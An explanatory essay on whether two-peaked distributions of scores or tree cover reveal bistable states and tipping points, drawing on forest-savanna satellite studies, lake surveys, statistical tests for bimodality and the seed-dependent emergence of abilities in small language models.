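# Can a two-peaked distribution of scores reveal a sudden jump in AI abilities, or must the change itself be measured?

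## Jumps, tipping points and two-peaked distributions

Some systems respond gradually to changing conditions, while others seem to switch from one state to a very different one, with little in between. Ecologists have argued since the 1970s over how to recognise such a switch in lakes, coral reefs and forests. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now have a similar problem, because some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In both fields, the first evidence of a switch is often a histogram.

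One such histogram shows tree cover in the tropics. In regions with intermediate rainfall, satellite data show a lot of closed forest, a lot of open savanna and little land with a moderate amount of tree cover, as Paige, Patterson and Hastings recount in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026). The other comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), for which Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small language models to add long numbers. Runs of the same design differed only in their *seed*, the random number that fixes a model's starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the order of its training data. The training sums ran up to 35 digits and the test sums up to 40. At many model sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster.

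In a two-peaked (or bimodal) distribution, two ranges of values are common in the sample and the range between them is rare. A histogram taken at one moment can't show whether any single forest or model jumped from one range to the other, because it doesn't record change. Jumps may still be the reason the middle is empty, if no forest or model can stay there.

The *state* of a system is the quantity being tracked, such as tree cover or accuracy. The *driver* is the outside condition that changes the state, such as rainfall or model size. For a language model, size usually means the number of weights. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring rule.

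### One equation with two stable states

A single equation is enough to define most of the other terms:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the state, a is the driver, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes, all in arbitrary units. One can think of low x as sparse trees and high x as forest. In *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, Klose, Karle and colleagues (2019) use the equation, with adjustable coefficients, as a general model of tipping in shallow lakes, the Greenland ice sheet and ocean circulation. *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) uses the same equation to test a method of steering such systems.

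An equilibrium is a value of x at which dx/dt is zero, so x stays there. With a = 0, the equilibria are −1, 0 and 1. If x is nudged from 0 to 0.1, dx/dt becomes 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099, which is positive, so x keeps rising toward 1. If x is nudged to −0.1, it falls toward −1. The equilibrium at 0 is therefore *unstable*. If x is nudged from 1 to 1.1, dx/dt becomes 1.1 − 1.331 = −0.231, which brings x back toward 1. The equilibrium at 1 is therefore *stable*, as is the one at −1. The unstable point separates the starting values that lead to −1 from those that lead to 1. Ecologists call each set a basin of attraction.

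A system is *bistable* if it has two different stable states at the same value of the driver. The cubic equation is bistable only while a lies between about −0.385 and 0.385. The part of the equation without a, x − x³, dips to −0.385 at x = −0.577. While a is smaller than 0.385, dx/dt is negative at the dip, and a low stable state survives to the left of it. Once a is larger than 0.385, dx/dt is positive everywhere below the upper state, so x rises until it reaches that state. Symmetrically, the upper state disappears when a falls below −0.385.

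Suppose that a rises from −0.6 to 0.6, slowly enough for x to keep up, and then falls back again:

| Driver a | State x while a rises | State x while a falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| −0.30 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.60 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

As the driver a increases, x rises gradually from −1.22 to −0.58, then jumps to 1.15 at a = 0.385. As a decreases, x stays high until a = −0.385, where it drops from 0.58 to −1.15. Each of these two driver values is a *tipping point*, at which a stable state disappears and the system moves to another. The system shows *hysteresis* because it switches up and down at different driver values. Between the two tipping points, the state depends on the system's history as well as the driver, so at a = 0, x can be either −1 or 1.

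In real systems, random disturbances can carry x over the border between the basins before a reaches the tipping point. A system can also linger where no stable state exists. At a = 0.40 the low state no longer exists, but near x = −0.577 the speed is only 0.015, and x takes nearly 20 units of time to get through. (At a = 0, a small disturbance mostly dies out within one unit.) Anyone who measures the system during this slow passage will find x low and may well conclude that it is stable there. A state that is not stable but lasts long enough to be observed often is called a *transient*.

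### Four things called a discontinuity

The mildest change that people call a discontinuity is a steep but continuous curve. Changing the equation to dx/dt = a − 0.05x − x³ leaves exactly one equilibrium for every a, and it is stable. The response is still steep near a = 0, where raising a from −0.01 to 0.01 moves x from −0.14 to 0.14. An equal step near a = 1 moves x by only 0.007. When a falls again, x returns along the same curve, without hysteresis. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) write in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* that shallow lakes can have pronounced hysteresis as nutrients build up, while deeper ones may respond steeply but smoothly.

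CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that language models were poor at three-digit addition up to a certain scale and then improved sharply. When researchers gave partial credit for individual digits, the improvement was smooth. Researchers disagree about how many other sudden jumps in ability would also look smooth under finer scoring.

A tipping point with hysteresis is a much stronger claim, since it requires two stable states and a different threshold for switching in each direction. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is the standard ecological example. Its underwater vegetation collapsed in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus built up. According to Scheffer and colleagues, the plants recovered only when phosphorus fell well below the concentration at which they had vanished.

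An AI counterpart needs a driver that a researcher can turn up and down on the same system. Model size is a poor candidate because each size is ordinarily a separate model with its own training run. Regularisation strength, which sets how heavily training penalises large weights, is a better one because a researcher can change it and go on training the same network. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with very small linear networks that had two features of the data to learn. Above a critical strength, the state in which the network has learned the weaker feature disappears, through the same collision of a stable and an unstable equilibrium as in the cubic equation. Below that strength, this state coexists with one in which the network has not learned the feature.

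Ersoy and Wiesner then chose a strength of 0.32, at which both states exist, and trained two networks with the same data and settings but different starting weights. The network with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). The other had already been trained above the critical strength, so it began without the weaker feature. It stayed that way for about 5,500 epochs, until the random noise of training pushed it into the other state.

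Linear networks are very different from language models, but the same pattern appears in nonlinear networks. In *Geometry of Learning* (2025), the same two researchers trained nonlinear networks with two hidden layers at increasing regularisation strengths. When each network started from the previous one's weights, the good state lasted to higher strengths than when every network was trained from scratch. Near the transition, some of the networks trained from scratch learned the task and others failed.

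The evidence is weaker for actual language models. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, reports "hysteresis" in models with 7 billion weights, after fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The study varied a setting for how hard the training pushes towards the preferred answers. One group of runs had 200 training steps at a setting of 0.01, and the other had 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Averaged over five seeds, the score on a few logic questions was +0.29 for the first group and −0.12 for the second, where a positive score means that the model favoured the right answer. This is path dependence, but it doesn't show two stable states, because the second group also had twice as much training and 200 steps may be too few for either group to have settled.

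Both opening histograms show a gap in the distribution across systems, which are patches of land in one and training runs in the other. Each histogram compares the systems at one moment, so it doesn't show whether any of them is changing.

That leaves a break in a trend over time, where a single system or average follows a steady course and then departs from it. Vegetation in the Sahara declined gradually for millennia and then collapsed between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago. *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer and Carpenter, 2003) opens with this example, for which the evidence is a record of dust in the seabed off the African coast.

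In AI, researchers can look for such a break within a single training run by using *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses checkpoints of the Pythia language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds at each size. Training as a whole went smoothly, but particular abilities appeared suddenly when the model learned certain attention patterns, which are ways of linking one part of a text to another. The timing of these changes depended on chance.

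### Why one kind of discontinuity does not imply another

Tipping points, gaps and trend breaks often occur together, so people treat one as evidence of another, but none of them guarantees either of the others.

A system with tipping points need not produce a two-peaked distribution. If a hundred copies of the cubic equation at a = 0 all start below zero, they all end up at −1, and the histogram has one peak even though the system is bistable. There need not be a break in any trend either. Nothing tips if a never reaches 0.385, and if many sites tip at different times, the average can hide the jumps. For example, if two of a hundred forest sites in a drying climate collapse abruptly each year for fifty years, the total forest area falls in a straight line. Scheffer and Carpenter describe models of varied terrain with this kind of smoothing, in which the dry sites lose their trees first and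 the moist, fertile ones keep them much longer.

The same hundred sites also have a gap in their distribution without a break in the trend. In year 25, half are forested, half are bare and none are in between, yet the trend line is still straight.

A gap can also arise without a tipping point. Consider many systems that follow the earlier steep curve, dx/dt = a − 0.05x − x³, with drivers (a) spread evenly from −1 to 1. Their states (x) range from −0.98 to 0.98, but only 15 per cent lie in roughly the middle half of that range, between −0.5 and 0.5. The histogram therefore has a peak at each end and a trough in the middle. Yet each system has a single stable state and would move smoothly through the trough if its driver changed.

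A break in a trend can often be explained by a sudden change in the driver itself. Scheffer and Carpenter give a sudden change in temperature as an example, and add that a steep threshold response can have the same effect. If every lake in a district receives the same extra load of nutrients in the same year, the record breaks in that year even though each lake has only one stable state. The lakes may well form a single peak both before and after the change, with no lasting gap. The trapped network of Ersoy and Wiesner had two stable states and changed abruptly after 5,500 epochs, but noise caused the change while the driver stayed constant, so the network did not cross a tipping point.

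### Extrapolating towards a jump

This matters to forecasters because they rely mainly on extrapolation, which works when an ability changes smoothly but fails when it jumps. In the cubic equation, for example, the low state is −1.00 at a = 0 and −0.79 at a = 0.3. A straight line through those two points gives about −0.6 at a = 0.6, but the true value is 1.22. More data from before the switch would not have helped much because, as Scheffer and colleagues note, a system on a stable branch changes little before it tips.

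In AI, the corresponding worry is about *emergent abilities*, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. CSET's example is a model that, at a certain scale, becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. If the ability comes without warning, there is less time to prepare safeguards. A steep but continuous curve is less of a problem in principle, because a forecaster who knows of a smoother underlying measure can extrapolate from it. But CSET points out that researchers devised the smooth measures only after seeing the jumps.

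When scores across random seeds form two peaks, a plot of score against model size can jump even if the share of successful runs has risen only gradually. Developers usually train one model at each size, and the run at one size may happen to land in the low cluster and the run at the next size in the high one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecaster has to predict both the chance that a run succeeds and the accuracy of successful runs. One run per size gives almost no information about the chance of success.

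## The argument from two peaks to two stable states

In October 2011 the journal *Science* published two studies of tropical tree cover. Ecologists already suspected that forest and savanna were two stable states of the same land, but their evidence came mostly from models and from local observations of sharp transitions. Both studies covered whole continents, using estimates of tree cover from MODIS, an imaging instrument on NASA satellites.

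Hirota et al. (2011), in *Global Resilience of Tropical Forest and Savanna to Critical Transitions*, counted how often each level of tree cover occurs in one-square-kilometre blocks of Africa, Australia and South America. Blocks with about 20 per cent cover (savanna), about 80 per cent (forest) or almost no trees were common, while blocks near 60 per cent or near 5 per cent were rare. Over a wide range of rainfall, the savanna peak stayed near 20 per cent and the forest peak near 80, while the share of blocks in each peak changed. This is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because if tree cover simply tracked rainfall, the peak should shift towards higher cover in wetter regions.

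*The Global Extent and Determinants of Savanna and Forest* (Staver, Archibald and Levin, 2011) identifies the climate in which both states occur. In Africa and South America, tree cover rose predictably with rainfall up to about 1,000 millimetres a year, and above 2,500 millimetres the canopy was always closed. Between those limits, savanna and forest were both common where the dry season lasted less than seven months, but tree cover between 50 per cent and 55 or 60 per cent was rare. Australia had no second peak because it had little dense forest, which the study attributes to a monsoon that concentrates the rain in a few months. The presence of fire, but not soil texture, distinguished forest from savanna at intermediate rainfall.

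The two studies differ on the number of states, probably because Staver and colleagues left out areas of bare soil, as Wuyts, Champneys and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tropical tree cover in a heterogeneous environment*. All the accounts agree that there is a gap, but they place its edges differently. Shen, Levin and Patterson (2026) put it at 40 to 70 per cent cover for sub-Saharan Africa in *Spatial modeling of forest-savanna bistability*.

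Inferring bistability from the gap requires assuming that the tree-cover values observed more often are more stable. Wuyts and colleagues call this assumption plausible, and it has been proved for one simple class of systems.

### Why stable states produce peaks

Imagine the state x as a ball on a hilly landscape whose height at x is U(x). The ball rolls downhill at a speed equal to the slope, and random disturbances jostle it as it goes:

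dx = −U′(x) dt + s dW

Here U′ is the slope of the landscape, dW is a random kick with an average of zero, and s is the strength of the noise. Valleys of U are stable states, and hilltops are unstable equilibria. The cubic equation dx/dt = a + x − x³ fits this form, with U(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − ax. When a = 0, the landscape has valleys at −1 and 1 and a hilltop at 0, which is 0.25 higher than the valleys.

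Let p(x, t) be the probability density of x at time t, which is the curve that a histogram of very many such systems would approach. It changes according to the Fokker–Planck equation:

∂p/∂t = ∂/∂x [U′(x) p] + (s²/2) ∂²p/∂x²

The first term on the right describes systems rolling downhill, and the second describes noise spreading them out. In the long run the two effects balance at every x, so the net flow of systems past any point is zero:

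U′(x) p + (s²/2) p′ = 0

Dividing by p gives p′/p = −2U′/s². The left side is the slope of log p, so log p equals −2U/s² plus a constant, and therefore

p(x) ∝ exp(−2U(x)/s²)

The density is high where U is low, so each valley produces a peak and each hilltop a trough. With a = 0 and s = 0.5, the density at either peak is e² (about 7.4) times the density in the trough.

The same formula explains how the peaks can change height without moving much. Raising a from 0 to 0.1 shifts the valleys only slightly, to −0.95 and 1.05, but makes the valley at 1.05 deeper than the one at −0.95. With s = 0.5, the peak at 1.05 becomes about five times as tall as the other. If a stands for rainfall and x for tree cover, this closely matches the pattern Hirota et al. found.

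### Working backwards from the histogram

Climate scientists turned the formula round before ecologists used it on forests. Solving for U gives

U(x) = −(s²/2) log p(x)

so anyone with a good estimate of p can draw the landscape. Livina, Kwasniok and Lenton (2010), in *Potential analysis reveals changing number of climate states*, named the method and applied it to ice-core records of Greenland's temperature over the past 60,000 years. For most of the period before about 25,000 years ago they detected two states, which fits the usual view that the climate of the ice age switched between cold and milder phases. After that they detected only one, until the ice age was ending.

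Potential analysis begins by smoothing the histogram into a continuous curve. Livina and colleagues replaced each observation with a small bell curve whose width was 1.06 times the standard deviation of the data, divided by the fifth root of the number of observations. For 1,000 tree-cover values with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the width is about 8 percentage points. Much narrower bell curves would leave spurious bumps, and much wider ones could merge two real peaks. Livina and colleagues then took the negative logarithm of the smoothed curve and fitted polynomials to it.

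Their rule counts one state plus another for every two inflection points in the fitted landscape, so a place where a slope merely flattens counts as a state. They chose it because it picks up changes in the number of states sooner. But for the cubic equation, the inflection points are at −0.577 and 0.577 whatever the value of a. Even with perfect data, the rule would still return two states at a = 0.6, where the lower one no longer exists. For tree cover, Staal, Dekker and colleagues (2016), in *Bistability, Spatial Interaction, and the Distribution of Tropical Forests and Savannas*, used the stricter rule of counting only valleys.

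The method works well on artificial data. *Forecasting the underlying potential governing the time series of a dynamical system* (2012) reports a detection rate above 90 per cent with 400 to 500 data points, and 98 per cent with more than 1,000. Those figures show that the statistics are sound when the data come from the noise equation, but they can't show that forests follow that equation.

Even if forests do have two stable states, a histogram doesn't show how fast they change. If U and s² were both ten times as large, every system would change ten times as quickly, but the histogram would be the same. Potential analysis recovers the shape of U, but its vertical scale depends on s, which has to be obtained from another source.

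### Many places instead of many years

The ice cores recorded one system for tens of thousands of years. The satellite studies covered a very large number of places over a short period and treated the variation between them as a stand-in for the history of a single place. Ecologists call this *space-for-time substitution*. Paige and colleagues trace the idea to A. S. Watt, who in 1947 described patches of different vegetation in seven plant communities. It is popular because switches between stable states seldom happen within the span of a field study.

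Ergodic theory could justify the inference from two peaks to two stable states if the system is ergodic, meaning that the share of time one patch spends in each state equals, in the long run, the share of patches in that state at any one moment. A snapshot of many patches would then be as good as an endless record of one. Paige and colleagues object that a bistable system is not ergodic, because a patch that starts in one basin stays there.

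The noise in the equation eventually pushes every system over the hilltop, but the wait can be very long. Kramers' formula, the standard estimate, gives an average wait of about 33 units of time for the cubic equation with a = 0 and s = 0.5. With s = 0.2, a small disturbance within a valley still dies out in about one unit, but the average wait to cross is about 1.2 million units, so for practical purposes the system never crosses.

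Paige and colleagues therefore base the substitution on weaker requirements. Together, the sampled patches must occupy more than one basin, and each patch must have had enough time to approach its basin's stable state. The histogram will then have a peak at each stable state and a trough near the unstable equilibrium.

This makes the positions of the peaks reliable, but not their heights. Suppose that 90 of 100 systems start in the lower basin, with a = 0 and s = 0.2. The lower peak will stay nine times as tall as the upper one over any practical period of observation, even though the two valleys are equally deep. This is a problem for some uses of the tree-cover data. Hirota et al. use the fraction of sites in a given state, among those with the same rainfall, as one measure of that state's resilience. Staal and colleagues find the rainfall at which the forest and savanna peaks are equally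 tall and infer that the two states are equally stable there. Their estimates are 1,760 millimetres a year for South America and 1,580 for Africa. Both inferences are valid only if the sites have moved between basins often enough that their starting states no longer affect the peak heights, or if they started in the right proportions.

### Five premises

The argument from two peaks to two stable states depends on five premises. If any of them is false, readers can draw the wrong conclusion from the histogram, even with a very large sample.

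1. The systems share the same conditions, so that one landscape describes them all. Hirota et al. acknowledge that their sites also differ in topography, soil, human pressure and the variability of rainfall, and that this widens the range of rainfall over which each state appears. Staver and colleagues came closer to meeting the premise by restricting the length of the dry season as well as the rainfall.

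2. The instrument does not create the gap. MODIS tree cover is an estimate from satellite images, and Staal and colleagues accept that it has biases. They rely on a validation study, and on independent data from the Landsat satellites, for their view that the two peaks are real.

3. Each system has had time to settle. The exponential formula describes the long run, and even the weaker version of the argument needs each system to be near the stable state of its own basin. Shen and colleagues put forest dynamics on a time scale of decades, so land that burned or lost its trees a few years before the satellite passed may still be on its way somewhere else.

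4. The noise does not depend on the state. The derivation treats s as a constant. If disturbances are stronger at some values of x than at others, systems can pile up where the noise is weak, whether or not there is a valley there. Ross, Laitinen and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing community dynamics from limited observations*, note that ecologists have often treated the number of peaks and the number of stable states as interchangeable without this condition.

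5. The sample reaches both basins. This fails for the hundred copies of the cubic equation that all started below zero. Unlike the other failures, this one can only hide bistability.

The noise equation reduces a whole ecosystem to one number and ignores any influence of one patch on its neighbours, such as the spread of fire or seeds. Livina and colleagues add that it leaves out oscillations and non-random outside forces. But if a system follows the equation and meets the five premises, two peaks in the underlying distribution do mean two stable states.

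### Testing for two peaks

A histogram from a finite sample can have two humps by chance. In *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) proposed a test that doesn't require choosing a bar width or amount of smoothing. It uses the sample's cumulative curve, which shows the share of the sample at or below each value. If a distribution has one peak, its cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If it has two, the curve is steep, then flatter, then steep again. The *dip* is the largest vertical distance between the sample's curve and the closest cumulative curve of a one-peaked distribution.

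The test judges whether a dip is too large to be chance by comparing it with the dips in random samples from a flat distribution, the one-peaked case that is hardest to tell from two peaks. A significant result indicates two or more peaks. The test assumes independent observations, as R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality* specifies. Neighbouring blocks of forest share weather, soil and fires, so a million of them provide much less information than a million independent sites would.

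A mixture model starts from the idea of two groups. The analyst fits a single normal (bell-shaped) curve to the data, then a weighted sum of two, and compares them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of observations, k is the number of adjustable parameters and L measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. One normal curve has two parameters, and a mixture of two has five: two means, two standard deviations and the share of the data in each group. With 1,000 observations, the three extra parameters add about 21 to the BIC, so the mixture must raise ln L by more than about 10 to have the lower BIC.

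A mixture of two normal curves can fit the scores better than a single curve even if the scores don't have two peaks. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) shows that an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart. A normal curve bends upwards only at points more than one standard deviation from its mean, and the combined curve dips in the middle only if the midpoint is that far from both means. When the means are exactly two standard deviations apart, the top is flat. Combining the heights of adult men and women gives roughly this shape, according to *How flat is a normal mixture on top?* (Cook, 2022). With enough data, BIC will identify two groups whose means are only one and a half standard deviations apart, though their combined distribution has a single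 peak. Two normal curves may also get a better BIC than one when the scores come from a single lopsided group.

The dip test has the opposite weakness, since it can miss two real peaks. When the means of two groups are three standard deviations apart, the trough is still 64 per cent as high as the peaks; at four, it is 27 per cent. The documentation for a widely used version of the test, Maechler's *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, includes an example with two groups of 50 whose means are three standard deviations apart, in which the result is usually not significant.

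Staal and colleagues combined the methods. For each band of rainfall they drew 1,000 tree-cover values and called the sample two-peaked only if the mixture had the lower BIC and also did better on a similar criterion with a smaller penalty, the dip test was significant, and the peaks lay on either side of 50 per cent cover. This is a strict test for each sample. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and used a more lenient threshold for the band as a whole, reporting results if at least a tenth of the samples passed.

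The choice of scale also matters. Hirota et al. plot their histograms after an arcsine transformation, which stretches some parts of the range more than others. The transformation spreads observations more thinly where it stretches the scale more, so it can deepen a trough or fill one in. It also affects the premise about noise, because noise that is constant on one scale will generally vary with the state on an unevenly stretched one.

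### What ecologists ask for beyond the histogram

Scheffer and Carpenter wrote in 2003 that field observations could hint at alternative stable states, but that a diagnosis needed experiments and models. According to Paige and colleagues, a convincing experiment would keep every environmental condition fixed, start populations at different sizes, and check whether they settle into different states and stay there. They say such experiments are mostly infeasible for whole landscapes. When conditions change more over time than they vary from place to place, they recommend long-term observation rather than a single snapshot.

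In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) offer a more practical procedure for survey data. They studied 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States, with nutrients as the driver and chlorophyll as a measure of algae. In their view, data from a single year are not strong evidence for or against two stable states, because ordinary variation between years obscures the pattern. They therefore averaged each lake's data over one to five years and tracked the distribution of chlorophyll, how well a straight-line model predicted chlorophyll from nutrients, and the distribution of the *residuals*. Residuals are the differences between the actual and predicted values, and they are useful because they exclude the variation that the driver explains.

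In simulated lakes with two stable states, longer averages made the two peaks clearer, both in chlorophyll and in the residuals, but did not improve the fit of the straight line. In simulated lakes without two stable states, longer averages improved the fit and produced no second peak in either distribution. The real lakes behaved like the second group. Among the 99 lakes with five years of data, nutrients explained 71 per cent of the variation in single-year values and 84 per cent in five-year averages. In the simulations, the residuals still revealed lakes that switched states partway through, despite the averaging. The larger limitation is that only about a ninth of the lakes had records long enough for the five-year comparison.

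A second visit to the same sites also shows which way each one is moving. Ross and colleagues developed a statistical method that combines many very short records of this kind and estimates the landscape and the noise separately. In simulations of a bistable system with constant noise, the method detected both stable states in 71 to 89 per cent of trials using 50 records of two measurements each, as long as the interval between measurements suited the speed of the system.

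## Two peaks without two stable states

Critics of the tree-cover evidence have mostly attacked the first premise, that sites with the same rainfall also share the same conditions in other respects. A small example shows why it matters. Suppose that every site follows

dx = (b − x) dt + s dW

where b is a local condition that nobody has recorded. Each site has exactly one stable state, at x = b. If b is −1 at half of the sites and 1 at the other half, then with s = 0.5 the two groups have means 5.7 standard deviations apart, and a histogram of all the sites has two clear peaks. Anyone who sorted the sites by b would find a single peak in each group.

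### Sites that differ in more than rainfall

Wuyts, Champneys and House (2017), in *Amazonian forest-savanna bistability and human impact*, tried this kind of sorting in the Amazon region. They fitted a logistic regression to a map of forest cover before modern settlement, to estimate the chance that a place had forest from its average rainfall, the seasonality of the rain and the soil. This gave them a single index of how well a place suits forest. An index of 0 means a 50 per cent chance of forest, 2.5 means 92 per cent, and 5 means over 99 per cent. They then compared the index with satellite tree cover in 2010, treating land within 3 kilometres of farms and towns separately from remote land.

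On remote land, forest and savanna showed the familiar overlap when plotted against rainfall alone, with both occurring between 1,400 and 1,900 millimetres a year. But forests and savannas with the same rainfall differed in how seasonal the rain was. When plotted against the index, they overlapped only between −0.9 and 0.8, where the chance of forest rises from 29 to 69 per cent. Near farms and towns, savanna occurred at index values as high as 5, where climate and soil make forest almost certain. Wuyts and colleagues attribute this to logging and to fires that spread into the forest from cleared land. Their simulation reproduced the pattern only when it included both logging and these fires.

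They accept that the remaining overlap on remote land may be true bistability on a smaller scale. Their index may also understate the overlap. The map of original forest drew partly on maps of potential forest and on expert judgement, so some of the agreement between forest and climate may have been built into the map.

Bistability could also explain the savannas near farmland. If many remote sites could be either forest or savanna but nothing has ever cleared them, they will all be forest. Logging and fire would turn some sites near people into savanna, creating a second peak there. Both explanations fit a map of tree cover in one year, but they differ on what would happen after the logging and burning stop. Wuyts and colleagues expect little hysteresis, so better land management should be enough for most of the forest to return. With strong hysteresis, the land would stay savanna until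 rainfall rose past the upper tipping point.

Researchers still use the static method to study the Amazon. *Critical transitions in the Amazon forest system* excludes land deforested by 2020, then applies potential analysis, which treats peaks in the distribution of tree cover as stable equilibria. The remaining data may still include damaged forest next to the cleared fields.

Neighbouring sites also affect one another, because fire and seeds spread. In 2019, Wuyts and colleagues analysed a reaction–diffusion model, which combines local growth and loss with spread between neighbours. When they left out savanna trees and human impact, the border between forest and grassland settled near an annual rainfall of 1,438 millimetres. Forest advances on the wetter side of this value and retreats on the drier side, even where an isolated patch could stay in either state. Physicists call such a value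 a Maxwell point. For the cubic equation it is a = 0, where the two valleys are equally deep. A survey of this landscape would show plenty of dense forest and open land but little in between, although almost every level of rainfall has only one lasting state.

The same model can also support the case for bistability. When Wuyts and colleagues raised the growth rate of savanna saplings from 9 to 13 per cent a year and let more of them become adult trees, some simulations again had two stable states, savanna and woodland. In others, forest and savanna replaced each other in irregular cycles. Such cycles could also produce two peaks, though neither state would be stable.

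### Gaps made by the instrument

MODIS records reflected light, and a *regression tree* converts its readings into an estimate of tree cover. A regression tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the readings. Places with the same answers fall into the same group, or node, and get similar estimates.

In *Detecting bifurcations and alternate stable states in vegetation with remote sensing* (2013, followed by a journal article in 2014), Hanan, Tredennick and colleagues tested whether this method could create gaps. They invented tree-cover values for Africa, with every level of cover equally common, and matching satellite readings. They then used a regression tree to estimate the cover from the readings. The estimates had strong peaks and gaps that the invented values lacked.

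In *Analysis of stable states in global savannas*, Staver and Hansen (2015) objected that invented data are a poor guide to the errors in the real product. When they examined those errors, they found that calibration bias did not explain the gap between low and high tree cover. According to *MODIS VCF should not be used to detect discontinuities in tree cover* (Gerard, Hooftman and colleagues, 2017), Staver and Hansen also pointed out that the test used a much cruder regression tree than the real one, with 9 nodes instead of 109.

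But Staver and Hansen conceded that the product resolves tree cover poorly below about 20 to 30 per cent, so it can't be used with confidence to look for separate peaks there. This undermines Hirota et al.'s evidence for a treeless state distinct from savanna, because that evidence depends on a gap near 5 per cent. Hanan, Tredennick and colleagues (2015) accepted several of the points in a reply also titled *Analysis of stable states in global savannas*, but still doubted that a method built on discontinuous steps should be used to test for discontinuities.

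Gerard and colleagues identified a second possible source of gaps, in the examples used to train the regression tree. The makers of the product took Landsat images with pixels 30 metres across and sorted the pixels into four classes:

| True cover of a pixel | Value it received |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0% |
| 11–40% | 25% |
| 41–60% | 50% |
| 61–100% | 80% |

They then averaged the pixels over each 500-metre square. A square enters the training data as 50 if every pixel has 58 per cent cover, but as 80 if every pixel has 62 per cent. Variation within a square makes the jump less abrupt but can still bias the average. When half of the pixels have 55 per cent cover and half have 65, the training value is 65, although the true average is 60.

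In simulated landscapes where trees thinned out gradually, most training values fell at or near 0, 25, 50 or 80 per cent. Gerard and colleagues conclude that this clustering could explain why the satellite product has few values at 8 to 18, 33 to 45 and 55 to 75 per cent.

Their objection weakens the most persuasive part of the 2011 evidence, that the peaks stay near 20 and 80 per cent cover as rainfall changes. Peaks created by the four classes would stay in place too, and one of the classes has a value of exactly 80. But the classes should also create a peak at 50 per cent, and Wuyts and colleagues found very few places with 40 to 60 per cent cover in their data.

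Checks on the ground settle only part of the question. In Zambia, regression trees trained without the four classes reproduced the continuous range of tree cover in independent data, whereas the standard product had too few values near 10 and 40 per cent. Gerard and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive around 60 per cent, which matters more for the gap between savanna and forest. Wuyts and colleagues cite satellite data on canopy height, in which low and high tree cover correspond to separate peaks for short and tall vegetation. The gap is therefore probably real, but its edges are uncertain.

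### States that last without being stable

A histogram has a peak wherever systems spend a lot of time, even if they eventually leave. Abbott and Dakos (2020), in *Mapping the distinct origins of bimodality in a classic model with alternative stable states*, studied this with a standard model of two competing species:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) + noise

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) + noise

Here N₁ and N₂ are the population densities, r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates, and α₁₂ is how strongly species 2 holds back species 1. Without noise, if both α values are below 1, the species coexist in a single stable state. If both are above 1, there are two stable states, because whichever species is established keeps the other out.

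Even when coexistence is the only stable state, the model has an equilibrium with species 2 alone. This equilibrium is a *saddle*, which the system approaches from some directions and leaves in others. Noise can drive species 1 almost to zero while species 2 fills the space. In one example that Abbott and Dakos plot, r₁ is 0.1 and α₁₂ is 0.721, so when species 1 is this rare, it grows at a rate of only 0.1 × (1 − 0.721) = 0.028 per unit of time. Without further noise, it would need about 25 units to double. Anyone who sampled the system during this recovery could easily conclude that species 2 had outcompeted species 1.

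Abbott and Dakos combined 50 strengths of competition with 50 strengths of noise. They ran each of the 2,500 combinations 50 times, for 1,000 time units, and analysed the second half of each run. To count peaks, they fitted mixtures of one to five normal distributions to the two densities and chose the mixture with the lowest BIC.

Two peaks tended to appear at a noise strength of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, whether the model had one stable state or two. With one stable state, two peaks generally required more noise, and the number of peaks varied more between runs. But these differences were small, and Abbott and Dakos think they would have to be about tenfold to be useful for diagnosis, because an ecologist in the field has no second system to compare the noise with.

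Choosing mixtures by BIC can overcount peaks, especially here, because the model resets negative densities to zero and so skews the distributions. Still, an ordinary histogram of the example with r₁ = 0.1 and α₁₂ = 0.721 has two peaks.

Shoemaker, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating the underlying structure of stochasticity into community ecology*, describe laboratory flour beetle populations that seemed to have two stable states. A 1998 analysis concluded that one was a saddle, an unstable equilibrium. *Tree Cover Bimodality in Savannas and Forests Emerging from the Switching between Two Fire Dynamics* presents a model in which tree cover across many simulated sites has two peaks at a single moment without any bistability.

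Satellite data suggest that many real sites have not settled either. On remote Amazonian land with a positive forest index, Wuyts and colleagues found median gains in tree cover of up to 20 per cent between 2000 and 2010. They suggest that these sites were recovering from natural disturbance or responding to a changing environment.

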